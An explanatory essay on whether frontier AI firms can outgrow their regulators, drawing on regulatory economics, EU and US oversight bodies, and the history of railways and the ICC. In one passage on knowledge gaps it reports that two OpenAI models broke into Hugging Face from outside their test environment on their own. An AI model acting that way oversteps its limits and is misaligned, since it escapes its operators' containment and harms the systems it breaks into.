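# Whether AI firms can outgrow their regulators through capital and compute

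## What it means for a firm to outgrow its regulator

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Compute means both the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run these models, and the amount of calculation they supply. Governments use compute as a rough guide to which models to watch because officials often learn what a model can do only after its training has finished, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains. A common threshold for extra scrutiny is $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations in training.

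Over the last few years, governments have written rules for AI companies and set up public bodies to oversee them. Some economists and AI researchers doubt that this arrangement can last. They argue that frontier developers hold so much capital and compute that they can become larger than the bodies overseeing them, and more important to the state. Part of the industry is also uneasy. Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that Amodei dislikes how much power has become concentrated in AI companies, "overnight" and by accident.

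The idea is much older than AI. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means wrote that the modern corporation could "compete on equal terms with the modern state" and might one day supersede it. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, revives the argument with a ranking of companies and governments by their 2015 revenue, in which 69 of the top 100 were companies. The ranking somewhat overstates the companies' relative power, because governments also have power over money they don't collect. They can raise taxes or make rules for how firms earn and spend. Zingales also notes that the largest corporations still lacked the power to wage war and the legal power to detain people.

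### The argument in four steps

Applied to AI, the claim runs as follows.

1. AI rewards scale: more capital and compute buy better models.
2. Scale therefore draws capital and compute into a few firms.
3. Those firms gain resources, knowledge and importance to the state faster than public bodies do.
4. Rules then stop binding, because the firms can break, evade or rewrite them at a price they are willing to pay.

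Steps 1 and 2 rest on fairly ordinary economics. A developer pays once to train a model and can then serve it to any number of customers, so the biggest seller has the lowest training cost per customer. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue that economies of scale, rising training costs and shortages of data and talent push the market towards a few firms. They also saw rivals catching up with the leader. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of the rest, but by November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. xAI could spend enormous sums, though, so its rise is better evidence against monopoly than against concentration among very rich firms.

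Competition of this kind gives a government other suppliers to buy from, which matters a good deal for step 4. It does not make a regulator bigger, though, and a regulator can be smaller than each of five competing firms.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that compute owners will become entrenched only if ever-better performance stays valuable. If it does, whoever can keep raising their spending will control capabilities that smaller players cannot reach. If customers need only a certain level of performance, the lead only delays smaller players, though possibly for a long time. *AI and the Economy* (2026) notes that new technologies have displaced many firms that once looked unassailable.

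In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a route to step 4 that doesn't require any firm to defy anyone. Rivalry with China and a desire for growth lead policymakers to exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. The exempted companies grow and buy up their suppliers and customers. Governments fund them and guard their secrets, until the boundary between the industry and the state disappears. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk rather than a forecast, and thinks the danger is smaller if advanced AI turns out to be cheap to build. On this route the exemptions come first, and the firms' size is partly a result of them.

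Ajeya Cotra takes this idea furthest in a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence. If AI speeds up AI research so much that a lead of a few months becomes a vast lead in ability, police and armed forces might be unable to defend themselves against the leading company's systems without using those same systems. If the chief executive controlled them, the company would have outgrown the state itself. This scenario depends on how fast the speed-up is. When Cotra wrote, the top companies were within months of one another and their products were fairly interchangeable.

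### Three senses of outgrowing

Step 3 bundles together three things that need separate names.

- A resource gap is the difference in money, staff and compute between a firm and its regulator. A village council with one part-time lawyer faces one when a supermarket chain appeals against a planning decision.
- A knowledge gap is what a firm knows about its own technology and conduct that its regulator cannot find out or check. Most drivers have one with their garage.
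- Strategic dependence is a state's reliance on a firm for growth, defence or public services, which makes sanctions costly to the state itself. A town whose only big employer is a paper mill will think twice before closing it over a dirty river.

All three have plausible counterparts in AI. On resources, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that industry groups have more means and more motive to shape legislation than the scattered public does. This imbalance is one route to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

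The knowledge gap was evident in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had, on their own, broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The EU's enforcement powers over such models had not yet taken effect, so the case is better evidence of what officials did not know than of what they could have found out.

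On strategic dependence, *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) observes that a few large American firms supply much of the cloud computing, model access and software tools that public agencies use. Renting such a service does not give an agency the expertise to inspect it, alter it or leave it.

A firm can be far ahead of its regulator in one of these senses and not in another. A national dairy may have many times as much money as the food inspectorate, but an inspector can still test the milk. A ten-person biotechnology start-up may understand its product far better than any official but have no money to fight the regulator. Nobody can shut down a city's water company, even if it is modest in size and technically simple.

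These problems need different remedies. A bigger budget narrows a resource gap and, if it pays for experts with a right of access, some of the knowledge gap. It does little about strategic dependence, which shrinks only when the state can get what the firm provides elsewhere or do without it. The EU, for example, could hesitate to ban a model even if it knew everything about it. Korinek and Vipra note that the EU has no leading developer of its own and risks driving foreign ones away if its rules become too heavy; both Google and Anthropic released early models late in Europe.

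### Regulator, evaluator and state

A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce rules for a firm, such as an authority that can order a car recall. An evaluator, such as a magazine that crash-tests cars, tests a firm's products without having that power. The state is the whole government, including the legislature, courts, treasury, police and armed forces. A carmaker that ignores a recall faces the rest of the state, not only the regulator.

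A small agency can bind a much richer firm because the courts and the legislature can back it. If the firm refuses an order, the agency can ask a court to enforce it. A judge can add a penalty for each day of refusal, and officers of the court can seize money or property if the firm will not pay. If the law proves too weak, the legislature can pass a stronger one.

The agency must notice the breach, prove it and sustain the case through appeals. Gaps in resources and knowledge make this harder. Strategic dependence instead influences the ministers and legislators who decide whether to back the agency at all.

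The East India Company, which Zingales discusses, is an old example of dependence at that level. It began in 1600 with a trading monopoly meant to last 15 years and kept some part of it for 233, with the help of lobbying, bribes and a £3.2 million loan to the British Treasury. Parliament ended the monopoly in 1813 for most goods and in 1833 for tea. The US Congress also eventually curbed corporate power by statute. It banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907, strengthened antitrust law in 1914 and broke up banking and utility groups in the 1930s. Those who think states remain dominant can fairly cite all of this, but their opponents can answer that Parliament took more than two centuries to end the Company's monopoly.

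States also start far ahead of firms. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. A firm could therefore be much larger than the agency that regulates it and still be small compared with the agency's country.

### Who oversees frontier developers at the end of 2026

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator. OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) describes it as the sole authority supervising providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models across the EU. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, goes through its powers under the AI Act:

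- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model directly, with access to source code.
- Article 93 lets it require a provider to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 lets the Commission impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A maximum fine that rises with turnover keeps pace with a growing firm, whereas a fixed sum would become negligible. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In September a Commission spokesman said publicly that the Commission could recall models "in extreme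 cases". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considered it new for such a remark to be made in connection with actual incidents.

The United States has no federal regulator specifically for frontier models. Its specialist body is an evaluator inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers, voluntary standards and tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It lists no power to make rules, although outsiders sometimes take the centre for a watchdog. The centre's listed duties also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Until recently it was called CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand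 causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the new name follows an executive order of September 2026 telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence".

The UK AI Security Institute is also an evaluator. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* judges that the institute has more influence within its government than CAISI, its American counterpart, has, though it too lacks direct regulatory powers. The article says that nobody in the US federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI.

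Other American agencies can act against frontier developers under general powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a broad ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and Ruiz notes in *Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence"* that it confirmed a probe in the autumn of 2026. The Commerce Department administers export controls and used them in 2026 to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, the department's evaluator was only peripherally involved, and the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The evaluator could not compel anyone to act, although the department that housed it had the legal power to take a leading model off the market.

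*Who Can Change Course?* cites a July 2025 count in which all 50 US states had introduced AI legislation and 38 had adopted or enacted around 100 measures in different fields. Most of these have little to do with frontier models, but a 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with civil penalties for breaches.

### What would count as evidence

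The size of the resource gap alone is weak evidence that a firm has outgrown its regulator, since regulators have often been smaller than the firms they regulate. The claim holds only if step 4 follows from step 3, so it has observable consequences.

| Question | For the claim | Against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Do capital and compute gather in a few firms? | The same developers keep the lead as costs rise | Cheaper rivals catch up and take their customers |
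| Is the knowledge gap widening? | Regulators keep learning of serious incidents from company announcements | Inspectors find faults that a firm had missed or hidden |
| Do rules still change what firms do? | A firm ignores an order, or treats fines as a running cost | A firm delays or withdraws a product, at real expense, because a regulator demanded it |
| Can the state still prevail? | A government has the power and the wish to act, and backs down because it needs the firm | A government sanctions a firm it relies on, and the sanction holds |

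Several common kinds of evidence that a firm has or hasn't outgrown its regulator are weaker than they look. A regulator that brings no cases may be powerless, or its threats may work well enough that it doesn't need to bring any. A firm's compliance shows little about the regulator's power if the firm drafted the rule. If no law ever gave the regulator power, firms can't have outgrown it. Weak oversight is therefore evidence of outgrowing only if growth in the firms' capital and compute weakened that oversight or keeps legislators from strengthening it. A president who blocks a model by decree shows that the state is strong, but not necessarily that its regulators are.

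The merger that Carvalho describes is the hardest case to assess. If officials and executives come to run AI together, the public may have lost its regulator even though firms obey every order and pay every fine. The test is whether anyone outside the partnership, such as a court or a newly elected legislature, can still stop it.

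## What theory predicts when a firm has more resources than its enforcer

A firm has a reason to break a rule when escaping the sanction costs less than obeying. The subversion cost is what a firm must spend to escape a sanction by legal delay, lobbying, concealment or corruption. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) built an economic model around this cost in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* to explain why the United States turned from lawsuits to regulatory agencies between 1887 and 1917, as its railways and factories grew.

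### Why courts fail before regulators

In the model, a firm of scale $S$ can take a precaution that costs $C$ per unit of output, or $SC$ in total. An accident does harm worth $D$ per unit of output. For some firms, the precaution cuts the chance of an accident from $P_1$ to $P_2$, enough to justify the cost. For the rest, a share $\pi_\alpha$ of all firms, it makes no difference.

A society can leave the firms alone or try to make them careful in one of three ways:

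- Under strict liability, a court makes the firm pay after any accident.
- Under negligence, a court makes the firm pay after an accident only if it had skipped the precaution.
- Under regulation, an inspector looks for the precaution itself and fines firms that lack it, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

Glaeser and Shleifer do not model lawsuits and regulation working together, though they note that advanced economies have plenty of both.

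In the model, an inspector catches an offender with probability $p$, which is assumed to be greater than $P_1$ because an inspector can often spot a missing guard on a machine before it hurts anybody. Under regulation, an offender saves $SC$ and expects to lose $pF$, so the fine, $F$, must be at least $SC/p$. Under negligence, the fine must be larger because the offender pays only if an accident follows, which is less likely than being caught by an inspector. Strict liability needs the largest fine because even careful firms must pay for the accidents they have, so being careful reduces their expected payments but doesn't eliminate them.

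The firm can also resist enforcement by hurting a judge or inspector through complaints to superiors, personal attacks, delay or donations to political opponents. The official gains something from enforcing the law, such as a promotion or a clear conscience, and gives way once the firm can inflict harm at least as great as that gain. The firm must spend $X$ to reach that point. If it faces a fine above $X$, it will spend $X$ instead, so each system works only if $X$ is larger than the fine it needs.

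The table gives the paper's conditions. The last column is an invented example with $C = 1$, $p = 0.5$, $P_1 = 0.1$, $P_2 = 0.05$ and $X = 100$.

| System | Smallest fine that works | Condition | Largest firm it can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $SC/(P_1-P_2)$ | $X/S > C/(P_1-P_2)$ | 5 |
| Negligence | $SC/P_1$ | $X/S > C/P_1$ | 10 |
| Regulation | $SC/p$ | $X/S > C/p$ | 50 |

If firms grow while $X$, the cost of subverting enforcement, stays the same, strict liability fails first, then negligence, then regulation. Courts are easier to subvert than regulators because they rely on rare, large payments, which a firm will spend more to avoid than a modest fine. Glaeser and Shleifer think that American firms and the harm they did grew during the nineteenth century, while the cost of subverting a court did not.

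In the illustration, no system works past a scale of 50, and the best policy is to do nothing. The firm will skip the precaution with or without a law, and if there is a law, it will also waste money on subverting it.

Leaving firms unregulated can be best even where regulation would work, because the inspector can't tell which firms have no use for the precaution, so all of them have to take it. Regulation is then worth having only if $D > C/((1-\pi_\alpha)(P_1-P_2))$. With the same numbers, and a fifth of firms having no use for the precaution, an accident would have to do more than 25 units of harm per unit of output to justify regulation.

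The middle row of the table assumes that firms for which the precaution is useless have fewer accidents than firms that could benefit from it but don't take it. If the first group has more accidents, a negligence rule pushes those firms to take the useless precaution too. Regulation then works as well as negligence, with smaller fines.

Glaeser and Shleifer illustrate the "do nothing" case with an anti-monopoly commission that Russia set up in 1992. It could not stand up to large enterprises and did not try. Instead it drew up lists of small firms, such as bakeries, which often had to pay bribes to be removed. A regulator that big firms have outgrown may therefore still appear active. Their example of regulation working better than courts is also from the 1990s. Poland set up an independent securities regulator, while the Czech government left fraud to the courts. The Polish stock market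 developed rapidly and the Czech one collapsed. They chose these cases to fit the model, so the cases make it plausible but don't really test it.

In the model, firms also have a reason to grow. Subverting the law costs a firm $X/S$ per unit of output, so the cost per unit falls as the firm gets larger. This advantage disappears when two rich opponents meet in court, because each can outbid the other and $X$ rises with the stakes. A frontier developer is in that position when another giant firm sues it, but not when a single user does.

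The ranking of regulators above courts is somewhat fragile because it depends on when the firm spends $X$. The conditions in the table assume the firm spends it only after being caught, but elsewhere in the paper the firm invests in subversion beforehand. A firm that must pay in advance will do so only if $X$ is less than $SC$, the full cost of the precaution. Regulation and negligence then fail at the same firm size, and only strict liability fails at a smaller one. Large companies keep lawyers and lobbyists on the payroll all year, so the version with advance spending may describe them better.

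*Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* objects to the ranking on broader grounds. It argues that neither courts nor regulators are better in general, because people can subvert both, and that features such as whether rival interests can contest a decision matter more than which kind of body makes it. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that regulatory capture became a serious problem after the Second World War. In their account, American courts had by then become much harder to corrupt, and by the end of the century juries were awarding such large damages that some companies sought regulation as protection.

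This disagreement matters for AI because *Law Proofing the Future* recommends relying on courts and long-standing general law instead of new rules for AI. By Glaeser and Shleifer's reasoning, that is good advice unless AI firms have grown large enough to subvert the courts.

The opponent's strength matters too. *The Injustice of Inequality* (Glaeser, Scheinkman and Shleifer, 2002) models a judge who puts some value on ruling correctly, while each side has some power to punish the judge for taking its bribe and then ruling against it. A wronged party who is weaker than the offender wins only if the judge's integrity outweighs the difference in power between the two parties. A resource gap therefore does damage mainly where officials are easy to corrupt. In the model, the gains from doing harm grow with the sums at stake, but the cost of bribes does not.

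### A worked example

A simpler version of the same reasoning is useful for thinking about AI firms. A sanction deters a firm if

$$p \times \min(F, X) \geq G$$

where $p$ is the chance of detection, $F$ the sanction, $X$ the subversion cost and $G$ the firm's gain from breaking the rule. The smaller of $F$ and $X$ counts because the firm will choose whichever is cheaper.

As a made-up example, suppose that $p$ is 0.5, $F$ and $X$ are both 10 million dollars, and $G$ is 2 million. The firm expects to lose 5 million and gain 2 million by breaking the rule, so it obeys. It could grow to two and a half times its size before breaking the rule became profitable.

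Now suppose the firm grows tenfold and $G$ becomes 20 million. The expected loss is still 5 million, so the rule no longer deters the firm. Perfect detection would raise the loss only to 10 million. A tenfold increase in the fine would not change the expected loss, because the firm would spend 10 million on subversion instead of paying 100 million. At the old rate of detection, both $F$ and $X$ must reach 40 million to deter the firm. If inspectors caught four offenders in five, 25 million each would be enough.

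| Quantity | As the firm grows | What a legislature can do |
|---|---|---|
| $G$, the gain | Rises roughly with sales | Limit mergers or split the firm |
| $F$, the sanction | A fixed sum stays put; a share of turnover rises | Change it by statute |
| $p$, detection | Falls if the knowledge gap widens, but more employees and customers can report offences | Grant inspection rights, protect whistleblowers, pay for experts |
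| $X$, subversion cost | May hardly rise, and may fall once the firm has a large legal and lobbying staff | Protect officials' jobs, fund litigation, shorten appeals, restrict moves into industry |

The EU's fine of up to 3% of turnover therefore solves only part of the problem, because it makes $F$ grow with the firm but leaves $X$ unchanged. An order to withdraw a model works in much the same way. A bigger firm loses more sales, but it can still pay to have the order delayed or lifted.

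The economist Gary Becker showed in 1968 that a state could save on inspectors by catching few offenders and punishing them very harshly. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that this backfires when offenders can subvert the law, because a harsher penalty gives them more reason to do so. They think sensible reforms either raise $X$ or reduce the size of firms, and that much of the American reform programme of the early twentieth century did one or the other. Civil service reform, for instance, made officials less dependent on party bosses whom businesses could buy.

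The formula leaves out things that could make a regulator stronger. Executives may fear prison or disgrace more than a fine that shareholders will bear, and many people obey the law without calculating. The formula also treats $F$ and $X$ as separate, but a very large $F$ can frighten the politicians who are supposed to back the regulator, especially if they need the firm.

### Firms that want a regulator

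In 1971 George Stigler, also at Chicago, argued that industries often want a regulator and get it to work for them, unlike the firms discussed so far, which want to escape theirs. Carrigan and Coglianese explain his reasoning in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. The state can coerce people, which no firm can legally do, and an industry can profit by getting the state to use that power on its behalf. The industry may ask for subsidies, control over who enters the market, restrictions on substitute products, or fixed prices. Subsidies are usually not its first choice, because newcomers can claim a share of them, whereas a barrier to entry keeps newcomers out.

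A safety rule can be a barrier of this kind. If every developer must spend 20 million dollars a year on audits, one with sales of 20 billion dollars can easily afford it, while a start-up may have to close. An exemption for models already on the market would give established developers a further advantage. A leading developer's support for a rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule will restrain that developer. It is also poor evidence that the rule is bad, because one rule can serve both private and public interests. Carrigan and Coglianese fault Stigler for assuming that the two conflict.

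Stigler expected the industry to win contests over regulation because each firm has far more at stake than any one voter. His prediction depends more on how concentrated the industry is than on how large its firms are. Five firms can agree on what to ask for more easily than five hundred, and each keeps a larger share of what they win. Stigler allowed that small businesses might do better in politics than in the market, because political outcomes depend on votes as well as money.

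His evidence was thin. He found that American states set tighter weight limits for lorries where railway hauls were short, and took this as a sign of railway influence. But those states may have had more people living near the roads, and so more reason to keep heavy lorries off them. He called his own results on occupational licensing "not robust".

In 1976 Sam Peltzman put the theory into mathematical form and softened its conclusion. His regulator wants political support from consumers as well as from the industry, so it gives neither side everything. Peltzman also reasons, in a passage that *Law Proofing the Future* quotes, that the larger the group seeking a transfer, the fewer people are left to pay for it and the more each of them stands to lose. They resist harder, so the group's lobbying costs rise faster than its size. By this logic, a handful of frontier developers seeking a favour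 would meet weaker resistance from each person who pays for it than a large group would.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole brought information into the theory in 1991. In their model, a legislature relies on an agency to find out a firm's true costs. Suppose the firm can do a job for 60 million dollars but says it needs 100 million. If the legislature believes it, the firm keeps the extra 40 million. An agency that learns the truth can report it or keep quiet, and the firm would give up to 40 million, in money or favours, for its silence. To prevent this, the legislature can reward the agency more for reporting, or change the firm's contract so that the secret is worth less. Capture then depends on how much the secret is worth to the firm, and a rich firm with nothing to hide would have little reason to attempt it.

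Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, applies these theories to AI and warns that safety rules have "enormous potential" for capture. *Law Proofing the Future* draws three reasons from Metcalf's paper: the technology changes quickly, the industry knows more than its regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. It says agencies struggle to hire specialists, and even good specialists can't see from outside how a firm tunes its systems or weighs its risks. So officials ask the firms, which offer their own procedures as best practice. Rivals that work differently or have less money then struggle to comply.

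California's 2018 privacy law may be a case of partial capture. Legislators rushed it through to head off a ballot initiative funded by a wealthy property developer, and they weakened it by relying partly on wording from industry lobbyists. The law still gave users real new rights and prompted other places to consider similar laws.

Most scholars of regulation now think of capture as a matter of degree. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), Peltzman writes that the strong version of capture theory soon gave way to one in which several interests bargain. Industries often fight the creation of a regulator and then play a large part in running it, but even that influence can collapse. In 1971 Gerald Ford, then Republican leader in the House, killed a plan to deregulate American freight because the truckers' lobby had frightened so many members. As president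 in 1975 he made the same reform a top priority, and Congress enacted all of it within five years. Inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and the old system had become harder for Congress to maintain.

In the same collection, Richard Epstein suggests that public pressure tends to overwhelm an industry on a few notorious issues, but that the industry quietly weakens the new rules after voters have moved on. On this view, a famous AI incident would be a good time to pass a law, but the law might be weaker five years later.

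Another contributor, Andrei Shleifer (co-author of the subversion model), warns against blaming capture for every bad policy. He thinks the EU was slow to get Covid vaccines because its procurement officials had the narrow goal of getting a low price. An AI regulator could likewise write weak rules because its staff knew too little, or because legislators gave it the wrong task.

Finding attempts at capture is much easier than measuring their success. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin examined 100 articles published around four events: the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of capture. The count suggests that firms try often and in many ways. Measuring what they achieved would require knowing what the rules would have been without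 those attempts.

Designers of a regulator can also make it harder to capture. Stigler thought it pointless to preach at captured officials, and said the only cure was to change who supported the agency politically and what it rewarded officials for. In Laffont and Tirole's model, capture also depends on how much the agency can find out for itself. Regulators with their own test equipment and well-paid engineers need fewer favours from the firms. Such measures cost little by the standards of AI companies, but legislators who depend on the firms may not want to pass them.

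### When the state needs the firm

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, thought that business would have unusual power even if nobody lobbied. In *Politics and Markets* (1977) he pointed out that market economies leave decisions about investment and jobs to private firms. A government can forbid a firm to do something, but it usually can't order the firm to build a factory, so the government has to offer inducements. If a new rule makes investment less attractive, firms invest less, unemployment rises, and voters punish the government. This can happen without any executive making a threat or any firm trying to influence policy.

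The clearest theory of strategic dependence predicts that a firm's power grows with its share of a country's investment and with its ability to move that investment elsewhere. Singh and Reuel (2025) argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that in Singapore, where technology accounted for 17.7% of GDP in 2024, even the threat of relocation could deter strict oversight. The threat is weaker for investments a firm has already made. A data centre can't move once it is built, though its owner can build the next one abroad.

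Lindblom's argument does not easily explain the many occasions when governments have imposed costly rules on business. In the 1970s the United States passed a series of environmental and safety laws that industry opposed. A government that depends on business has more to lose by imposing such rules, but it may still find them worthwhile if voters are angry enough or if the firm has competitors ready to take its place.

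In 2017, Luigi Zingales sketched a theory in which firms use money to gain political power and use that power to make more money, much as the Medici family did in Renaissance Florence. The strength of this loop depends on factors outside the market, such as independent courts and media and campaign finance rules. For example, a hypothetical firm that spends $10 million on influence and earns an extra $30 million from it can buy more influence the next year. If a hostile press and an honest judge cut the return to $8 million, the firm earns less than it spent and the loop dies out. Glaeser and colleagues describe a similar loop in which inequality corrupts weak courts, and corrupt courts let only the well-protected become rich.

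Ian Bremmer, who heads the political-risk firm Eurasia Group, went further in 2021, describing a "technopolar" world in which a few technology companies shape events alongside states and sometimes in place of them. His main example in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* is Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Starlink kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion in 2022. Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, and the Pentagon could not change his mind.

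That case mainly shows Ukraine's dependence on a foreign supplier. Ukraine was a customer and had little legal power over SpaceX. Bremmer describes an American attempt at persuasion but mentions no legal order, so we can't tell from this case whether the United States could have compelled the company.

Bremmer revised the thesis in 2025. Governments had pushed back with export bans and industrial policy, which hurt companies that relied on open world markets and helped those close to their own state. The most advanced technologies also needed state support to grow. Some technology leaders therefore stopped trying to escape the state and tried to capture it. Musk's role in the second Trump administration is the chief example. Bremmer now fears a fusion of state and corporate power more than a victory for either. But power that depends on a president's appointment may not last, because the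 president can withdraw it. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and fell out publicly with Trump within days.

The revised thesis fits poorly with the idea of a firm outgrowing a state, since each side gets stronger by working with the other. Singh and Reuel build a scheme around this possibility, sorting dealings between states and AI firms by who acts and by whether the action strengthens or weakens the other side.

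| Who acts | Ways to weaken the other | Ways to strengthen the other |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Threaten to relocate; keep details of models secret | Supply growth, surveillance and military tools |
| State | Impose fines and export controls; break up monopolies | Offer subsidies, lenient rules and priority access to chips and energy |

A single firm can fit several categories. Singh and Reuel list Meta as a firm that undermines states, partly because Russian operatives used Facebook to interfere in the 2016 American election. Russia was more responsible for that than Meta, and Singh and Reuel concede that intent is hard to establish. When Meta's platforms became inconvenient for the Kremlin in 2022, Russia banned Facebook and Instagram.

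Their example of a firm that strengthens its state is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models run in hundreds of products and government services and censor what the law requires. Singh and Reuel add that such help can later make the state dependent on the firm, so the same contract could fall into a different category in ten years. They offer no measure of power, so their scheme can be used to classify cases but not to determine whether firms are gaining power relative to states overall.

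AI firms and states depend on each other. The firms need electricity, chips, building permits and export licences, and states influence access to all of these. Singh and Reuel cite a forecast that data centres worldwide will use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than twice what they used when the forecast was made. A firm with such large power needs is vulnerable to whoever controls the grid. But a state that used this leverage would also hurt itself if its hospitals and army relied on the firm's models. Much would then depend on which side could sooner replace what the other provides.

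### Questions for the evidence

The theories disagree on questions that only historical evidence and measurement can settle. Whether regulators can keep up with a growing firm depends on whether $X$ also grows. Glaeser and Shleifer take $X$ as given, though they acknowledge that good laws can raise it. Governments have grown. Lancieri and Zingales count 10 federal agencies with 15,000 workers in the early twentieth century and 117 with 1.4 million in 2019. But headcount is only a rough guide to how hard an agency is to subvert, and the largest firms grew over the same period.

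Stigler's reasoning implies that five rival developers who want the same rule could be as influential as one giant, whereas in Lindblom's account rivals make each firm easier to replace. So it matters whether political influence depends on a firm's size, its market share or its industry's ability to act together. The most useful cases for Lindblom's and Bremmer's theories are those where a government relied on a firm it had the legal power to punish and had to decide whether to do so.

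Timing is even harder to predict, because these models compare one state with another and mostly leave out how long the change takes. Glaeser and Shleifer think that American regulation arrived years, and possibly decades, after the growth of firms had justified it. Such a delay is tolerable if firms double in size every twenty years, but a firm that doubles every year could grow about a thousandfold during a ten-year delay.

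## Railways and the Interstate Commerce Commission

American railways are a useful test because the same firms faced weak federal oversight for about twenty years, then strong oversight. Before 1887 a railway set its own rates, and a customer who thought a rate unreasonable could only sue for damages, as the U.S. Supreme Court recalled in a 1932 case. The Interstate Commerce Act of February 1887 required rates to be "reasonable and just" and created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to oversee them.

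The law responded to complaints about uneven competition. Where several railways served a city, they cut their rates to win business and made up the lost revenue by charging more in towns with only one line. *Sunsetting the ICC* (Stone and Landry, 2004) describes small towns that went bankrupt trying to attract a railway because a town could not survive without one. Some states had already set up commissions with power over rates, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that only Congress could regulate interstate traffic.

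### A railway beside the federal government

The business historian Alfred Chandler compared the Pennsylvania Railroad, the country's largest, with the federal government, and later writers usually repeat his comparison. In 1891 the railroad employed more than 110,000 people, while the Post Office employed about 95,000 and the army, navy and marines together had about 39,000 men. In 1893 the railroad took in $135 million and the federal government $386 million. The railroad's shares and debt came to $842 million, not far short of the national debt of $997 million.

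Chandler's revenue figure covers all the lines the Pennsylvania controlled. Time gives $65 million for 1898, but only for the lines east of Pittsburgh and Erie. The Pennsylvania employed more people than any one part of the federal government, but fewer than the government's total of about 157,000 civilian employees.

The ICC was tiny next to the railways it regulated. Congress gave it $100,000 to last until June 1888, and the salaries of its five commissioners and their secretary used up roughly half of that. The Pennsylvania Railroad's revenue in 1893 was more than a thousand times the ICC's appropriation. In its first annual report, which the New Zealand Government reprinted in *Railway Rates, Etc., United States of America* (1888), the ICC cited an estimate that the country's railways had cost $7.25 billion to build and equip. It believed that about 500 operating companies came under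 the Interstate Commerce Act.

Those companies had sent in about 110,000 schedules, contracts and other papers. The ICC's clerks could acknowledge, sort and index them, but nobody had time to check whether the rates in them were legal. The ICC's lack of resources therefore left it ignorant of information it already held.

However, a railway with a thousand times the ICC's budget could still be unable to pay its bondholders. *Railroad Reorganization* (Daggett, 1908) records that in 1893 alone courts took over insolvent railways with more than 27,000 miles of line and almost $2 billion of capital.

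### How the railways blunted the law

The Act had some effect at once. Before 1887, railways commonly gave favoured customers secret discounts, known as rebates. In its first report, the ICC said that the evidence in its cases showed only one exception to the general abandonment of special rates, and that people who used to get rebates were complaining about the law. But the rebates came back. The National Archives counts the ban on special rates and the duty to file annual reports among the more successful parts of a law that was "not very effective" in practice.

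Some railways resisted openly. Section 4 of the Act prohibited a railway from charging more for a short journey than for a longer one that included it, if the circumstances were "substantially similar". The Louisville and Nashville Railroad told the ICC that it had not changed its method of setting rates since the Act passed, and that it couldn't make any considerable change. The ICC thought sudden changes would hurt the towns that had grown up around the old rates, so it asked railways to conform as fast as "business prudence" and the interests of those towns allowed. A bigger budget would not have removed that worry, because it came from the towns' dependence on the railways.

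Court procedure did more damage. If a railway ignored an ICC order, the ICC had to ask a federal court for an injunction. The Act required courts to treat the ICC's findings as "prima facie evidence", meaning that they stood unless someone rebutted them. Merrill (2011) explains in *Article III Agency Adjudication and the Origins of the Appellate Review Model* that the lower courts took this as permission to hear new evidence. A railway could therefore save its best evidence for the judge and win on facts that the ICC had never seen. The average case took four years to reach a final judgment, and the railway could keep charging the disputed rate in the meantime.

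Two Supreme Court decisions in 1897 took away most of the ICC's remaining power. The first, known as the Maximum Rate case, began with complaints from merchants' freight bureaus in Cincinnati and Chicago. In May 1894 the ICC ordered a group of railways to cap their rates to eight southern cities. The limit from Cincinnati to Atlanta, for example, was 86 cents per hundred pounds of first-class freight. The railways did not comply, and the ICC sued.

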